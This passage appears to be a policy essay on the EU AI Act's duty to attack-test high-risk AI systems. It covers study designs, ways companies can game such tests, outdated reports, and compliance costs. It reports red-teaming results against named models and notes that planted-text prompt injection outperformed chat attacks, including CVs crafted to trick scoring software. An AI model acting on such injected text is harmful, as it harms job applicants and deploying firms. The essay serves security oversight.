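The AI Act's staggered dates could help researchers measure the duty's effect on security. It applies to CV-scoring software and other Annex III systems from December 2027, but to AI in regulated products only from August 2028. One independent team could attack a sample of systems from both groups early in 2027, before most companies start preparing, and again in June 2028. The team would need the same amount of time and the same knowledge for each system, and would use some attacks that no company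 had seen.

Suppose the team breaks 60% of each group in the first round. In the second, it breaks 40% of the Annex III systems and 50% of the others. Security improved in both groups, perhaps because the underlying models did, so the rule might account for ten points of the 20-point drop among the Annex III systems. The researchers should also record how many findings each company fixed within 90 days, which would show whether the rule had affected repairs as well as test results.

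The study would need nearly 400 products in each group to tell 40% from 50% reliably. There may be enough, since the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the number of companies with high-risk systems to register at up to 7,425. But about 800 expert tests per round would be expensive. The result could also understate the effect, because by June 2028 makers of regulated products will be preparing for their own deadline. The researchers would also have to include new designs, since those already on sale are exempt.

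A cheaper experiment would use inspections. A national authority could randomly choose half of the makers of CV software and tell them it will read their test reports in six months. A team would then attack products from both halves. This would measure the effect of checking compliance, not the effect of the law itself, but the lack of outside checks is one of the law's weakest points.

### Tests bought in order to pass

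Critics expect required testing to become a formality because the company wants to pass, it chooses the tester, and no standard defines what counts as passing.

Competition data suggest that a company could easily make its product look secure by choosing attacks that don't work on it. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an Alibaba model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company with a product built on Opus could test it with attacks like those and truthfully report an attack success rate of zero. Irrelevant questions can also produce a misleading score. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, which testers need to attack with questions about banking to get a meaningful result.

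But even a basic test can identify the least secure products. Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier each failed against more than half of the 2,679 attacks that the organisers collected, so a company that builds on a similarly vulnerable model doesn't need highly skilled testers to learn that it has a problem. The case for a minimum test is weaker for products built on Opus 4.5, which failed against only 2.5%. A rule could require testers to include attacks that have worked on a highly resistant model, since those tend to work on other models too.

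A company can also get a good result by narrowing the scope of the test. If testers may attack only through the chat window, they will miss attacks that use planted text, which succeeded nearly five times as often in the 2025 competition. Testing only in English can also miss flaws. Srivastava and colleagues cite JailBench, a set of Chinese-language tests that exposed such flaws.

Every authorised test needs limits, so a rule can't ban narrow scopes. It could require the company to list every route by which outsiders' text reaches the model and to explain why the testers left any out. An inspector with no hacking skills could compare that list with the product's features and ask, for example, why nobody tested its email access.

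### Old reports and false confidence

A report can go out of date as soon as a supplier updates the model. When the organisers of the later competition ran the attacks they had collected on Google's models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. An old report on a product built on the earlier model could therefore make the product look much less secure than it is after the update. An old report can also overstate security. About 30% of the attacks worked on the version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that reasons before answering, and 35% on the version that doesn't, so a company that switched to the non-reasoning version to save money might weaken its product.

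This is a good argument against treating a yearly certificate as proof, but not against testing. Regression tests are easy to repeat once the company has automated them, and some findings stay valid longer than a success rate does. If testers discover that the alert assistant's account can delete tickets, that remains true until somebody changes the permission, even if the company switches models.

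False confidence may be the more serious problem, because a test report can reassure people who haven't read the list of unfixed flaws. BetaNews reports that 81% of security leaders in the 2025 survey were confident in their company's security, although 31% of the serious findings in Cobalt's tests remained open. A year later, Cyentia found that 57% of top executives thought their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, while only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. The two groups may not have come from the same companies, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

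Dropping the test wouldn't give those executives better information. Lagonsin (2026) writes in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that 18% of the organisations in the same survey didn't know whether they had suffered a security incident involving a language model, and that 86% deploy suppliers' tools without proof of security testing. Boards would be better informed if they saw the number and age of open findings beside the test result, and got those numbers from the people who make the repairs.

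### What it costs a small firm

Opponents of the AI Act often cite its cost, and one circulating estimate is €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes this range to the European Commission but names no document, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. The range is for complying with the Act, not for buying a penetration test. According to Mills, it is the extra cost for systems already covered by rules on product safety and quality management, and compliance would cost more for other systems.

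A study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance. The estimate covers training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Attack testing would presumably fall under robustness and so account for only part of the total.

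The largest disagreement concerns quality management, the system of procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the study, put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, but said that only a company with no existing system would pay the full amount. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission officials left this cost out of their estimate because they thought most AI companies already had such a system. That seems doubtful for a start-up that scores CVs, though it may be true of a company that makes surgical robots.

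DigitalEurope (2026), which lobbies for the technology industry, gives higher figures that it also attributes to the Commission. It says a small or mid-sized company could pay up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Companies that sell compliance services also have a reason to make the alternatives look expensive. AiActs' *EU AI Act Compliance & Risk Assessment Tool* advertises an automated check by saying that a legal audit costs €10,000 to €50,000 or more, which it calls 2.5% to 10% of the money available to a start-up that has raised €2 million. €10,000 to €50,000 is 0.5% to 2.5% of €2 million.

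The Commission's 2025 staff paper estimates that companies' costs would be about 34% higher without harmonised standards, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The 34% comes from a survey with only 44 responses, and some respondents gave no estimate. Still, a company that doesn't know how many test attacks the authorities will consider enough may well pay for more than it needs.

None of these totals shows what a small firm would pay for an attack test, but the burden would be heavier the smaller the firm. If a test cost €20,000 (an invented figure), that would be 0.2% of turnover for a company with €10 million in sales and 4% for one with €500,000. Exempting small firms would shift the burden to job applicants, who are harmed just as much if they lose interviews because somebody tricked a small company's software.

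There are cheaper ways to help. The makers of CV software are allowed to do the testing themselves, and they don't need an outside body to assess their quality system, for which BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day. They could share a library of CVs designed to attack the software and hire experts only for the attacks that software can't generate. A small firm can also reduce the testing it needs by removing permissions. For example, if its CV scorer can't send email, it doesn't have to pay for tests of whether a candidate could trick the scorer into sending one.
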